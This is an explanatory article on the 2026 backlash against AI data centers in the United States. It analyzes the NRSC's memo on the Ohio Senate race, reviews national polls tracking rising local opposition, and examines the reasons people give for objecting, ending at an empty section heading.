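# The public backlash against AI data centers and the August 2026 Senate Republican memo

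## The memo and the background to it

On 18 August 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, sent a one-page private memo titled "Ohio Data Center Risk" to leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies. The committee warned that public hostility to data centers, the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs, was endangering a Republican seat in Ohio, and that a defeat there would make politicians elsewhere unwilling to support the companies' next projects. The news site Axios obtained the memo, and *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive* (Isenstadt, 2026) made it public the following day. *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (ABC News, 2026) drew on ABC's own copy and described the recipients as AI companies operating in the state.

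### Data centers and the Ohio seat

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data. Web searches, streamed films and chatbots all depend on data centers. An AI data center is one that a company builds mainly to train or run AI models. The industry uses "hyperscale" to describe the largest sites, which can draw as much power as a city, and the few companies that build them. A typical data center holds thousands of servers, according to ABC News, and needs a great deal of land, electricity and cooling water but employs few people for its size.

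In August 2026 the US had more than 4,000 data centers online and another 3,000 or more proposed or in progress, according to Isenstadt. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, put the planned number at close to 3,000. These totals are at best a rough guide to the AI boom, because they include sites that serve ordinary cloud computing and count a small server hall the same as a giant campus. Electricity use is a better measure of scale. All US data centers together consumed about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, The Conway Daily Sun reported, and the Department of Energy expects a share of up to 12% by 2028. One proposed site in Utah, the Stratos project, would cover about 40,000 acres and might use 9 gigawatts, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Running at that level all year, Stratos would consume about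 79 terawatt-hours, a little under half of what all US data centers used in 2023.

Ohio has more than 200 data centers, the fifth most of any state by the figures ABC News cited. *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?* (Downs, 2026), an article for the conservative Daily Signal, ranks it sixth and mentions as many as 80 more by 2030. The day before the date on the memo, companies that the NRSC was addressing raised their stake in Ohio. The chip maker Nvidia announced a $1.5 billion investment in a data center in Pike County, in southern Ohio, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. *Data centers are animating Ohio politics* (Signal Ohio, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls it the biggest in America and that the plans include one of the country's largest gas-fired power plants.

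The midterms are the national elections held halfway through a president's four-year term. In November 2026 voters would choose the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. President Donald Trump's Republican Party risked losing its Senate majority. Ohio looked favorable for Republicans because Trump had won it by double digits in 2024, according to Common Dreams. But the Republican senator, Jon Husted, had never won a Senate election. Governor Mike DeWine had appointed him in 2025 to the seat that JD Vance left to become vice president, and a special election would decide who served the rest of the term. Husted's Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, had held Ohio's other Senate seat for 18 years before losing it in 2024.

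Both parties treated the Ohio race as one that could decide control of the Senate. The Senate Leadership Fund, the largest outside group working for a Republican Senate, had an April plan to spend $342 million on eight races, including $79 million in Ohio, more than in any other state, as Heartland Signal reported in *Republican PAC reveals $124 million spending plan* (2026). In late October, Williams (2026) still said in *Ohio's 2026 Senate race* that the race could influence control of the Senate.

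US senators have little formal say over where data centers go. In *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel refers residents with concerns to council members, township trustees and county commissioners, because those officials decide on land use and tax abatements. Darrell West, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told NPR that the federal government does not really play a role in permitting (*Voters are fed up with data centers*, MPR News, 2026). Data centers became an issue in the Senate race because Husted had courted the industry as lieutenant governor, and Brown's summer advertisements called him "the face of data centers in Ohio".

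### The committee's argument

The NRSC began by describing the race as a "dead heat" in its private polling. "The new ingredient (and the new problem) is data centers," it wrote. The committee said Brown had made them his "de facto opponent" and was using the issue "because it works."

As evidence, the committee cited three television advertisements from Brown that totaled more than 6,000 rating points, in a passage reproduced in Gizmodo's *Republicans Turn to Elon Musk and AI Super PACs for a Bailout*. One point is an audience equal to 1% of the viewers in a market, so 6,000 points are enough for the average viewer to see the advertisements 60 times. The committee also cited its own polling, which it said had found the attack "significantly more effective" than the usual campaign themes because the attack told voters something new about an emerging subject.

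That explanation is plausible, but it limits the finding. Polls that test campaign messages usually record people's reactions within minutes of hearing an attack, often without the other side's reply. By November, Ohioans would have heard Brown's attack dozens of times, along with Husted's answers, and it would no longer be new to them.

The committee wrote that no campaign or party committee could repair "the toxic brand of an entire segment of the economy". It said the companies that wanted to build data centers had to show Ohioans "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one", and that the issue would keep dominating the race until they did. Zhang (2026), in *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Begging AI Companies to Fix Public Hatred*, quoted the committee's view that Americans were "still making up their minds" and its advice that candidates should talk about making data centers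 pay for their own utilities.

The committee ended its argument by predicting that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians "will not go near the next one" and officials everywhere would treat Ohio as their reason to oppose the industry. The companies could easily take this as a threat. Signal Ohio, which obtained the memo independently, quoted its closing line, in which the committee predicted that politicians would learn "a cautionary lesson".

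Public polls showed a less even race than the committee described. Five days before the date on the memo, Blanton (2026) reported in *Economic anxiety and candidate concerns define Ohio Senate race* that a Fox News poll had Brown 8 points ahead. The Washington Examiner's *Sherrod Brown leads Jon Husted in Ohio Senate poll* gave the shares as 53% and 45%. A dead heat was still possible, since AARP (2026), the advocacy organization for older Americans, had found Brown ahead by only 48% to 45% in June. But in late September Brown again led by 8 points, 51% to 43%, in Marist Poll's *Midterm Elections in Ohio, September 2026* (2026). A committee that wants help has a reason to describe a race as even, since few donors will pay to rescue a candidate who is well behind.

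The Fox News polls also give little support to the claim that Brown's attack was working. Brown began it in July, Signal Ohio reported, but his lead in August was the same as in the Fox News poll that ended on 1 June, with no jump to match the committee's private results. The advertisements may still have helped him, because Republicans were advertising too and might otherwise have closed the gap. When Fox News asked Ohioans in August for their top issue, 40% chose inflation, which is hard to square with the committee's statement that data centers weighed on Husted "more than any other thing in this race". But the answer does not cleanly rank the two concerns, because some respondents may have had in mind electricity bills that they blamed on data centers.

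### The message test

The committee also offered some encouraging polling on a choice between two hypothetical candidates, in a passage Downs quoted in full. The Republican would allow data centers only where residents approve them in a local vote, and only if the facilities pay for their own power, water and other utilities. The Democrat wants to stop construction altogether, "which will cause America to lose the AI race to China". The committee wrote that Americans prefer the Republican "by overwhelming margins".

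Such a result supports few conclusions, even if the margins were large. The two candidates differ in party, their policy on local votes, who pays for utilities and whether the country loses to China, and a respondent who picks the Republican may care about any one of these. The wording also presents losing to China as an established consequence of the Democrat's policy, while it gives the Republican's policy no downside. A fairer test would keep the party label fixed and change only the policy, or would give each side its best argument.

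Brown did not fit the description of the Democrat either. His spokesperson told Downs that Ohioans should decide whether companies may build data centers in their communities, and Husted's spokeswoman, Amy Natoce, called the matter "a local decision" in the same article. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate nominee, Abdul El-Sayed, had called for a moratorium (a temporary halt to construction), but his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, endorsed a one-year moratorium in the week of the memo.

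Husted's experience raises a further doubt, because voters' preference between two described candidates did not carry over to the actual ones. In July he introduced a bill to make data centers pay for their own power, which is much of what the committee's hypothetical Republican proposes. According to the committee, the issue was still hurting him a month later. Perhaps too few voters had heard of the bill, or perhaps they did not believe him after his years of recruiting the industry.

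Outsiders also cannot check the numbers. The committee gave no question text, sample size or dates for its "overwhelming margins", and a phrase like "the American people" leaves it unclear whether the committee polled Ohioans at all. Fox News, by contrast, disclosed in *Ohio Senate and Governor* (2026) that a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly conducted its June survey of 1,015 registered voters drawn at random from the state's voter file, 762 by telephone and 253 online. Such details let others look for possible flaws in a poll, though they don't guarantee its accuracy.

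Public data support one part of the committee's idea. Echelon Insights' *August 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026) found that likely voters favored a ban on data centers near them by 52% to 33%, but switched to allowing them once the pollsters offered conditions on electricity rates, property taxes and other benefits. MPR News reported that a Republican operative gave NPR a similar account of the party's own research, in which the most popular answer was to allow data centers that pay for their own energy. Conditions therefore seem to matter to people, but these findings don't show whether a party wins votes by proposing them, particularly when the other party can propose the same ones.

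### A warning or a request for money

On its face, the NRSC was warning the AI industry about a threat to the industry's own interests, but the companies hardly needed the warning. Isenstadt reported that AI executives and senior Republicans had already told Axios that internal polls showed data centers to be as popular as spent nuclear waste, and that technology companies were hurrying to put together media campaigns. Many outside readers of the memo concluded that the committee wanted money.

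Katie Harbath, who formerly worked at the NRSC, called the memo "a bat signal to outside groups" and wrote that she had never seen anything like it, according to Gizmodo. These groups are chiefly super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate their advertising with candidates or parties. A New York Times article, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), similarly described the memo as a desperate plea for a rich industry to finance an advertising campaign. Signal Ohio wrote that the committee seemed to be asking the industry for cash, and that one AI-affiliated super PAC, Leading the Future, had raised $75 million for that year's federal elections.

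Harbath's clearest evidence was a remark by an unnamed Republican operative in Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*. The operative complained that Republican groups had spent months raising money from technology companies while holding back resources that could help candidates under attack. "Maybe they should stop trying to shake down these tech companies," the operative said of the NRSC, suggesting that it spend what it had raised instead. The remark confirms that money was a source of tension between the party and the industry, but it is an accusation against the memo's senders by someone whose clients and interests are unknown. The operative also claimed that the committee was holding back money it already had, while Harbath's reading requires only the weaker claim that the committee hoped others would spend.

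The NRSC has used a memo to direct money before. In August 2025 it urged donors to unite behind Senator John Cornyn in the Texas Republican primary and declared that Cornyn "will win Texas", as the Washington Examiner reported in *NRSC memo urges GOP to unite behind Cornyn in Texas Senate primary* (2025). A year later the Republican in that race was Cornyn's rival, Ken Paxton, whom the Texas Politics Project (2026) found trailing the Democrat by 42% to 39%. One failed forecast does not discredit the Ohio polling, but it is a reason to read a committee's private numbers as figures it chose to support its case for donations.

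PBS correspondent Lisa Desjardins interpreted the memo's line about a "toxic brand" as an attempt to say that Republican candidates were not at fault and that big technology companies had to change the message, as Desjardins and Anderson reported in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. This interpretation fits the memo's timing, eleven weeks before an election that the committee feared losing, and the memo could also have been a request for money. The committee did not answer a request for comment from the Cincinnati television station WCPO, which covered the memo in *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried*.

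Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that on 31 August Build American AI, a nonprofit with about $50 million and ties to Leading the Future, announced a campaign defending data centers that would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The announcement followed the memo, but the industry was already preparing to advertise before the memo leaked, so the sequence does not establish that the NRSC prompted the campaign.

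Democrats used the memo immediately. Brown's campaign manager, Patrick Eisenhauer, told Downs that Husted was begging "special-interest buddies" to bail him out, and the party began raising money off the leak, WCPO reported. Within a week, Climate Power, an environmental group that backs Democrats, told the party's campaign committees and possible 2028 presidential candidates in its own memo that opinion on data centers "is cratering" and that they should take advantage, Axios reported in *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026).

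Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, objected to the idea of the memo. In July she had imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. She told Axios that the push for better messaging was "tone deaf" and "wildly inappropriate", and that it was not the Senate's role to tell companies how to market their products. Her second point is slightly wrong, because the NRSC is a party committee and not an arm of the Senate. The charge of tone deafness is harder to dismiss. It implies that people object to what data centers do, and that better advertising would not address their complaint.

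Trump's view was closer to the committee's. At a White House event on the day the memo became public, he said that data centers could use "a little public relations help" but that any mayor or governor should want one for the jobs and taxes, ABC News reported. The venture capital investor Chamath Palihapitiya, responding to the memo, called the situation "a powder keg" and said that the AI industry had failed at the basics of selling itself, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In a post that Common Dreams quoted, the pollster Adam Carlson agreed that companies had neglected public opinion but said it was "probably too late" to repair it. He wrote that charm offensives would have worked better before the local backlash.

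### Three claims to test

The memo served a campaign purpose, but it also makes three claims that can be checked against evidence. The committee held that hostility to data centers is broad: strong enough to threaten a Republican in a state that Trump had won easily, and poised to spread "far beyond Ohio". Opinion polls and records of local protests can help test this if they separate Republicans from Democrats and cover people who live far from any data center as well as those who live next to one.

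The committee also treated the hostility as a matter of perception that companies can fix. A better explanation might win people over if data centers do not raise household bills or strain local water supplies, but if they do, explaining "who pays" will not help much until someone other than households pays. The committee partly conceded this when it advised candidates to demand that data centers cover their own utilities. The White House had taken a similar approach in March with its ratepayer protection pledge, in which technology companies promised to bear the power and grid costs of their sites. Judging the committee's claim therefore requires studies of electricity prices and measurements at the sites as much as tests of what changes people's minds.

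The most important claim for the party was that the hostility changes how people vote. People can dislike data centers and still choose a senator for other reasons, so the claim depends on salience, the weight that voters give an issue when they choose a candidate. Brown won the seat on 3 November 2026. His victory fits the committee's forecast, but opposition to Trump could also explain it, and more simply. In September, 41% of Ohio voters told Marist Poll that their vote for Congress would be mainly a vote against Trump.

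## Opinion polls: how many people object, and how fast opinion turned

Almost every national poll from spring 2026 onward found that more Americans opposed a data center near them than favored one. The level of opposition varied widely between polls. In the second week of August, just before the NRSC sent its memo, one pollster found 75% opposed and another found 46%. Differences in question wording and in the people surveyed probably explain much of that gap. It is clearer that opposition grew, because several pollsters asked the same question more than once and all of them recorded a rise.

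### The main national polls

Gallup first asked about building data centers in March 2026, when it telephoned a random sample of 1,000 adults between the 2nd and the 18th. Asked whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence", 71% were opposed and 27% were in favor, with a margin of sampling error of 4 points (Gallup, 2026). *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that 48% were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant when asked a closely matching question. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking about them in 2001 (Jones, 2026).

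The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of respondents opposed "the construction of new data centers in your area", 14% supported it and 25% answered "neither". The center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adults, mostly online, from 16 June to 19 July.

In June, Reuters and the research company Ipsos surveyed 4,531 people about data centers in the country and in their own communities. Only 33% agreed that building data centers rapidly was mainly a good thing, while 64% disagreed. A majority, 57%, opposed a data center in their own community, and 14% said they were fine with one.

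The highest figure came from Heatmap Pro, a data service of the energy news site Heatmap. According to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), 75% of the registered voters surveyed would oppose a data center near where they live, including more than 60% who would strongly oppose it. Heatmap Pro's pollster, Embold Research, surveyed 2,045 voters from 8 to 13 August by texting them a link to an online questionnaire.

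Polls from the following months found somewhat lower opposition. In September, TechRadar (2026) reported a Decision Desk poll in which 69% opposed data centers near their homes. CNBC's October figures showed 63% against a nearby AI data center and 13% for it, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,045 likely voters from 15 to 17 November, after the election, and found 57% opposed to a local data center and 35% in favor, an unusually high level of support (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*).

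### Why the totals differ

Annenberg had run an earlier survey from 17 February to 20 March, and Gallup's March interviews fell entirely within that period. Yet Gallup found 71% opposed and Annenberg 49%, a larger gap than two samples of the same public should show. The most likely cause is Annenberg's "neither" option, which 30% of its respondents chose, while only 3% of Gallup's gave no opinion. Among people who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's. Gallup's question seems to push undecided people to take a side, and they appear to divide in about the same proportions as everyone else. Annenberg's figure is therefore the better estimate of how many people object when they aren't pushed to take a side.

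A neutral option explains only part of the gap between the August polls. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,007 adults online from 8 to 12 August with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors building data centers. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reported that 46% opposed a data center in their community and 26% were in favor, which leaves 28% on neither side. Leaving those people out raises the opposed share to 64%, still 11 points below the 75% that Heatmap found among all its respondents. Heatmap surveyed registered voters, who tend to follow politics more closely than other adults, and reached them by text message, which people with strong opinions may be more willing to answer. These effects can't be separated using the two polls alone.

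People also object more when the proposed site is closer to their homes. Change Research, an American polling company, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April. Its report, *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), found that 53% opposed building data centers across the US, 65% opposed building them locally, and 73% to 74% opposed building on property near their homes. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* compared questions from three other pollsters and found the same pattern. Anyone who compares a national question from one month with a "near your home" question from the next could mistake a 20-point difference caused by wording for a change of opinion.

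In the Reuters poll, more people disagreed that building data centers rapidly is a good thing than opposed one in their own community, which seems to break this pattern. But people who accept data centers and want companies to build them more slowly would also disagree with that statement. Nearly everyone took a side on it, too, whereas 29% neither opposed nor accepted a local data center.

Mentioning AI made little difference to opposition in a Change Research poll, which gave some voters a description of data centers that mentioned AI and others one that did not. Opposition to building them nationally was 55% with the mention and 51% without it. If each version went to half the sample, chance alone could produce a gap of about that size. The difference was minimal for local construction.

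Public First found a larger effect when it named a purpose. Americans supported building more data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage by 42% to 24%, but split 31% to 33% on data centers for training AI models. (ITIF's press release wrongly calls the 42% a majority.) Many people may already assume that data centers are for AI. If so, leaving out the word "AI" would change little, while mentioning a familiar service such as banking would give them something else to picture.

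Some polls from the spring found much less hostility. Global Strategy Group surveyed 1,003 registered voters from 9 to 19 April for America Is All In, a climate coalition that wants data centers to run on clean energy. *Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) reports that voters supported building data centers in the US by 43% to 34% but opposed building them in their own community by 44% to 35%. Only days earlier, Change Research had found that voters opposed building them in the US by 53% to 36%. Both firms polled registered voters online, so the gap probably comes from how they recruited people or phrased the question.

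The coalition was arguing that wind and solar power would win people over, so it had a reason to present opinion as movable, but that doesn't show that its sample was skewed. Its survey is good evidence against the claim that a clear majority of Americans opposed the national building program in April. It doesn't undermine the finding about local sites, because support was 8 points lower on the local question than on the national one, close to the 10-point drop that Change Research found.

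### How fast opinion turned

Throughout 2026, the news organization POLITICO has polled people on whether they would support or oppose a data center within three miles of their home. In January, 37% supported one and 28% opposed it. Bordelon and Miller (2026), in *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers*, described most voters at that point as "blasé" or even mildly positive. By July, 41% were opposed and 24% were in favor, BTW Media reported. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) put opposition at 50% in late October, the highest in the series. The pollster's name changed from Public First to PF Global during the series, but POLITICO treats the results as continuous.

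Heatmap's series began earlier, and its August 2025 poll found 43% in favor and 42% opposed, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. Support had fallen to 21% by May 2026, according to Pluribus News. In June, YouGov found that 60% opposed a data center in their community, according to Draeger's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026). That share had reached almost two-thirds by the end of August, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026).

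| Poll | Location in the question | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research | Local area | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December 2025), 65% (April 2026) |
| Heatmap Pro | Near home | 42% (August 2025), 51% (February 2026), 71% (May), 75% (August) |
| POLITICO | Within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026), 41% (July), 50% (October) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Your area | 49% (February to March 2026), 61% (June to July) |
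| Rasmussen Reports | Your community | 52% (July 2026), 57% (November) |

The first four series differ in level but rose at a similar pace, between 2 and 3 points a month on average. The two longest are not fully independent, because Embold Research, which polls for Heatmap, is part of Change Research. A flaw in how the company finds respondents could affect both. But Annenberg and POLITICO used other pollsters, and their results make it unlikely that such a flaw created the trend.

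Some early supporters probably had no firm opinion. In March 2025, 65% of voters told Change Research that they supported building data centers across the US, but most had heard little or nothing about local projects. It is unclear whether the rise in opposition has slowed. Heatmap recorded a jump of 20 points between February and May and only 4 more by August, while opposition in the POLITICO series grew slightly faster after July than before.

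Annenberg published enough detail to check whether its rise could be an accident of sampling. A survey's percentage would vary somewhat if the pollster had drawn a different sample, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, it is

standard error = √(D × p × (1 − p) / n)

where D, the design effect, allows for the precision lost when a pollster weights the answers to match the population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supplies the figures:

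- Spring: *p* = 0.489, *n* = 1,330 and D = 1.68, for a standard error of 1.78 points.
- Summer: *p* = 0.606, *n* = 1,320 and D = 1.67, for a standard error of 1.74 points.

The standard error of the difference is √(1.78² + 1.74²), or about 2.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, 4.9 points. The rise was 11.8 points, which Annenberg calculated from unrounded figures. That is more than twice the margin, so chance is a very poor explanation.

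The formula treats the two samples as separate, but 1,241 people took part in both surveys. Among them, opposition rose by 12.5 points (95% interval: 9.0 to 16.1). Many of these people had therefore changed their answers, so a different mix of respondents cannot explain the rise. The share of all respondents who expected AI to affect the country badly was 42% in spring and 39% in summer, a difference within the margin of error.

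### Who objects

Democrats object most, but Republicans also lean against local data centers in most of these polls. In Gallup's March survey, 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans opposed them. In Annenberg's summer survey, the figures were 69%, 53% and 54%. Among Republicans in Heatmap's poll, opposition exceeded support by 43 points.

Some polls with more uncommitted respondents find no majority of Republicans opposed. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that in July, 33% of 2024 Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles and 34% supported one, while 53% of Kamala Harris voters were opposed. But even among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, CNBC found in October that 40% opposed a data center within 10 miles of home and 29% supported one.

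Republicans are much more favorable when asked about building data centers nationally. In a poll of 760 likely Pennsylvania voters for The Inquirer (2026), the New York Times and Siena University, conducted from 17 to 21 August, six in ten did not want the US to build data centers for AI, but just over half of Republicans wanted it to. In the Change Research survey, about half of Republican voters supported building nationally and a little over half opposed building locally, while fewer than a quarter of Democrats supported building nationally. A Republican candidate who praises building data centers nationally may therefore please about half of the party's voters and still lose many of them over a particular site.

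The evidence conflicts on which party changed more. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported growing polarization over the first half of the year, with opposition among Harris voters rising 20 points. Annenberg found a rise of 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans between its two surveys, but those changes have margins of error of about 7 and 8 points, so they are too close to rank. The POLITICO series starts earlier, so Democrats may have moved first, but that is a guess.

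Polls also differ on age. Annenberg found opposition highest among adults under 30, at 70%, compared with 57% among those 65 and older, though the gap had narrowed as opposition among older people rose 16 points since spring. Gallup found no meaningful difference by age. In April, Global Strategy Group found nearly the reverse of Annenberg's pattern, with people over 65 viewing data centers slightly unfavorably and young men among their strongest supporters. Much of this variation may be due to which young people each pollster reached.

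Gallup found that 76% of women and 68% of men opposed AI data centers, including 55% of women and 43% of men who were strongly opposed. The gap between women and men was much wider for nuclear plants, which 67% of women and 38% of men opposed. Data centers were opposed by 76% of people in the Midwest, which includes Ohio, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West. Each region accounts for only part of a 1,000-person sample, so small differences between regions mean little.

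Even in the West, large majorities can be critical of data centers. DHM Research surveyed 600 registered voters in Oregon from 23 to 28 July, and 71% had negative feelings about data centers that power AI. VanderHart (2026) reported in *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests* that 66% supported a temporary block on new ones, including 51% of Republicans.

Hostility extends well beyond people who live near a data center. A June poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, found that only a small fraction of opponents live near one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Global Strategy Group found that voters in counties with existing data centers held similar views to the general public. But in counties with a disputed project, 46% of rural voters viewed data centers unfavorably and 34% favorably, compared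 with 35% and 39% nationwide. A local dispute may turn residents against data centers, but residents who already dislike them are also more likely to start a dispute.

### How firm these opinions are

In Annenberg's summer survey 44% of people were "strongly" opposed, as were 48% in Gallup's, which suggests that many feel deeply about the subject. But respondents can easily choose the stronger word, and other answers suggest that many views were still forming. In January the Pew Research Center (2026) asked about five possible effects of data centers, and about a fifth of Americans or more were unsure about each one. E&E News reported early in the year that views shifted noticeably when a question linked data centers to Trump. Even in June, few people claimed to know a lot about data centers, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026).

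Milltown's respondents narrowly supported a data center near their home, by 38% to 34%, but favored a moratorium on building new ones by 49% to 16%. Some probably had no settled position and responded to whichever proposal they heard, though someone who wants a pause while officials write rules could consistently hold both views.

Annenberg's repeat interviews test this more directly. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers on data centers was 0.55, where 1 would mean the first answer perfectly predicted the second. For AI's expected effect on the country, it was 0.64. If everyone had become more hostile by the same amount, the correlation would have stayed high because people would have kept their positions relative to one another. The 0.55 correlation suggests that individuals shifted by different amounts or in different directions, though careless answers would also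 reduce it.

University of Virginia researchers surveyed more than 3,200 adults and found that 65% opposed a local data center, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). They asked everyone who did not support one what one-time tax rebate would change their mind. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would accept only a payment above $1 million. Answers about a hypothetical rebate are a poor guide to how people would respond to a real offer from a company, but the spread still suggests that some opponents would bargain and a sizable group would not.

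None of these measures shows how much data centers matter to voters compared with other issues. POLITICO came closest in October, when it asked about candidates who supported a nearby data center, and found that 41% of respondents would be less likely to support such a Republican and 39% such a Democrat. But the question asked only about data centers, and 46% did not know where their own House candidate stood on them, so many voters lacked the information to act on the issue.

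## Why people object: stated reasons, forced choices and message tests

The NRSC's advice to explain who benefits and who pays will win over fewer people if they object mainly to the use of water or farmland, or to AI itself. Researchers have studied people's reasons by asking open questions, offering lists of concerns, making people choose between concerns and analyzing what they write online. The results differ partly because the first worry people think of is not always the one that matters most to them.

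### Reasons in people's own words

In April 2026 Gallup asked members of its web panel why they favored or opposed a local data center. Jones reported that half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, including higher utility bills. Another 16% named pollution. Negative views of AI came up in 14% of answers, according to The Washington Times (2026). Supporters mostly talked about the economy, and 55% of them named jobs.

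An open question suggests no answers, so it is a good guide to what people are thinking about. But the replies are short, and whoever sorts them has to guess what they mean. Someone who writes "energy" may mean the power grid or a monthly bill, so bills may worry more people than Gallup's category for economic costs indicates. People also repeat reasons they have heard recently, which may not be why they first opposed data centers.

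The University of Virginia's June survey had similar results. According to the National Security Institute, opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment", while supporters' were "jobs", "community" and "future". Republicans and Democrats both mentioned water and power most, but Democrats mentioned the environment much more often than Republicans did. The institute considers data centers vital to national security and opposition a problem to solve, a view that would be unlikely to make it exaggerate worries about water.

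### Lists of concerns

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 2,202 registered voters from 17 to 19 July. The pollster asked voters how concerned they were about six possible effects of data centers. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% were very or somewhat concerned about higher electricity bills, 77% about taxpayer subsidies, 74% about water use and 73% about noise. On two nearly identical items about deals made without enough public input, 77% and 75% were concerned.

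Respondents could express concern about every effect on the list, and the wording encouraged them to by presenting each one as a fact, for example that "taxpayers are forced into subsidizing data center construction". The share who were "very concerned" varied a little more, from 42% for noise to 53% for bills. The list did not mention AI, so the results cannot show whether AI bothered people more than any of these effects. The University of Virginia researchers had a similar problem when they asked how much five factors had influenced people's judgment, because close to 80% of both supporters and opponents considered all five.

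The Pew Research Center got more varied answers by asking whether data centers were mostly good or mostly bad in five areas. In its survey of 10,548 adults from 20 July to 9 August, 54% said they were mostly bad for the environment, 50% for home energy costs and 49% for the quality of life nearby, but only 24% for local jobs and 21% for local tax revenue. All five shares had risen since January, as Kennedy reported in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026). The share for quality of life rose most, from 30%. Even the shares for jobs and tax revenue each rose 9 points, which suggests that some people had turned against data centers in general and rated them worse in every area.

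### Forced choices

The environmental group Climate Power had Blue Rose Research survey 5,428 people online from 30 January to 3 February. The pollster showed them random pairs of issues related to data centers and asked which was more concerning. People picked utility costs in 64% of the pairs that included that issue and energy consumption in 59% of its pairs, according to Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026).

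An example with invented numbers shows how such a score arises. Suppose the list has four concerns, and each cell gives the percentage of people who pick the concern on the left over the one at the top:

| | Bills | Water | Land | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | – | 55 | 67 | 70 | 64 |
| Water | 45 | – | 60 | 65 | 57 |
| Land | 33 | 40 | – | 55 | 43 |
| Noise | 30 | 35 | 45 | – | 37 |

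Bills score 64% because respondents choose them slightly more often than water and much more often than land or noise. This does not mean that 64% of people worry most about bills. The score depends on the other options, and would fall to 55% without land and noise. Respondents who worry about none of the four still have to pick one.

Climate Power's result is therefore good evidence that bills outranked the typical other item on its list, but the group chose the list, and it campaigns on energy costs. The test also doesn't compare data centers with voters' other worries. Blue Rose ran a separate forced-choice test of 40 national issues. AI ranked only 30th in importance but was rising faster than any other issue, according to Climate Power's *AI Data Center Research Brief* (2026).

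In August, Public First polled people about data centers with the pro-building think tank ITIF. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that water use was the critical factor in which data centers people would choose to build, ahead of permanent jobs. The pollster also asked what people would do with nearby land that had no other viable use. ITIF reported that 49% would leave it undeveloped and 33% would put a data center there. Many opponents therefore object even when a data center would not take the place of housing or shops.

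Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, used a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans to calculate which beliefs best separated supporters of data centers from opponents, rather than relying on people's own explanations. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. That gap shrank by about half once he accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as anything else he measured, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026).

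This can fit with Climate Power's finding on bills. Two-thirds of Ansolabehere's respondents expected prices to rise, and some of them must have been supporters, because opinion on data centers was then evenly balanced. A worry that both sides share does little to explain who objects. The quality-of-life result is less impressive than it looks. Saying a data center would make the community worse is close to saying you oppose it, so the two answers were bound to go together.

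Gallup's March figures also suggest that worry about energy does not sharply divide opinion on data centers. Among people worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% opposed a local data center, compared with 65% of those who were not worried. The gap was larger for the environment, with 78% of those worried about it opposed, compared with 52% of those who were not. Party probably accounts for part of that larger gap, since Democrats tend to worry more about the environment and are also more opposed to data centers.

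### What people write and say in public

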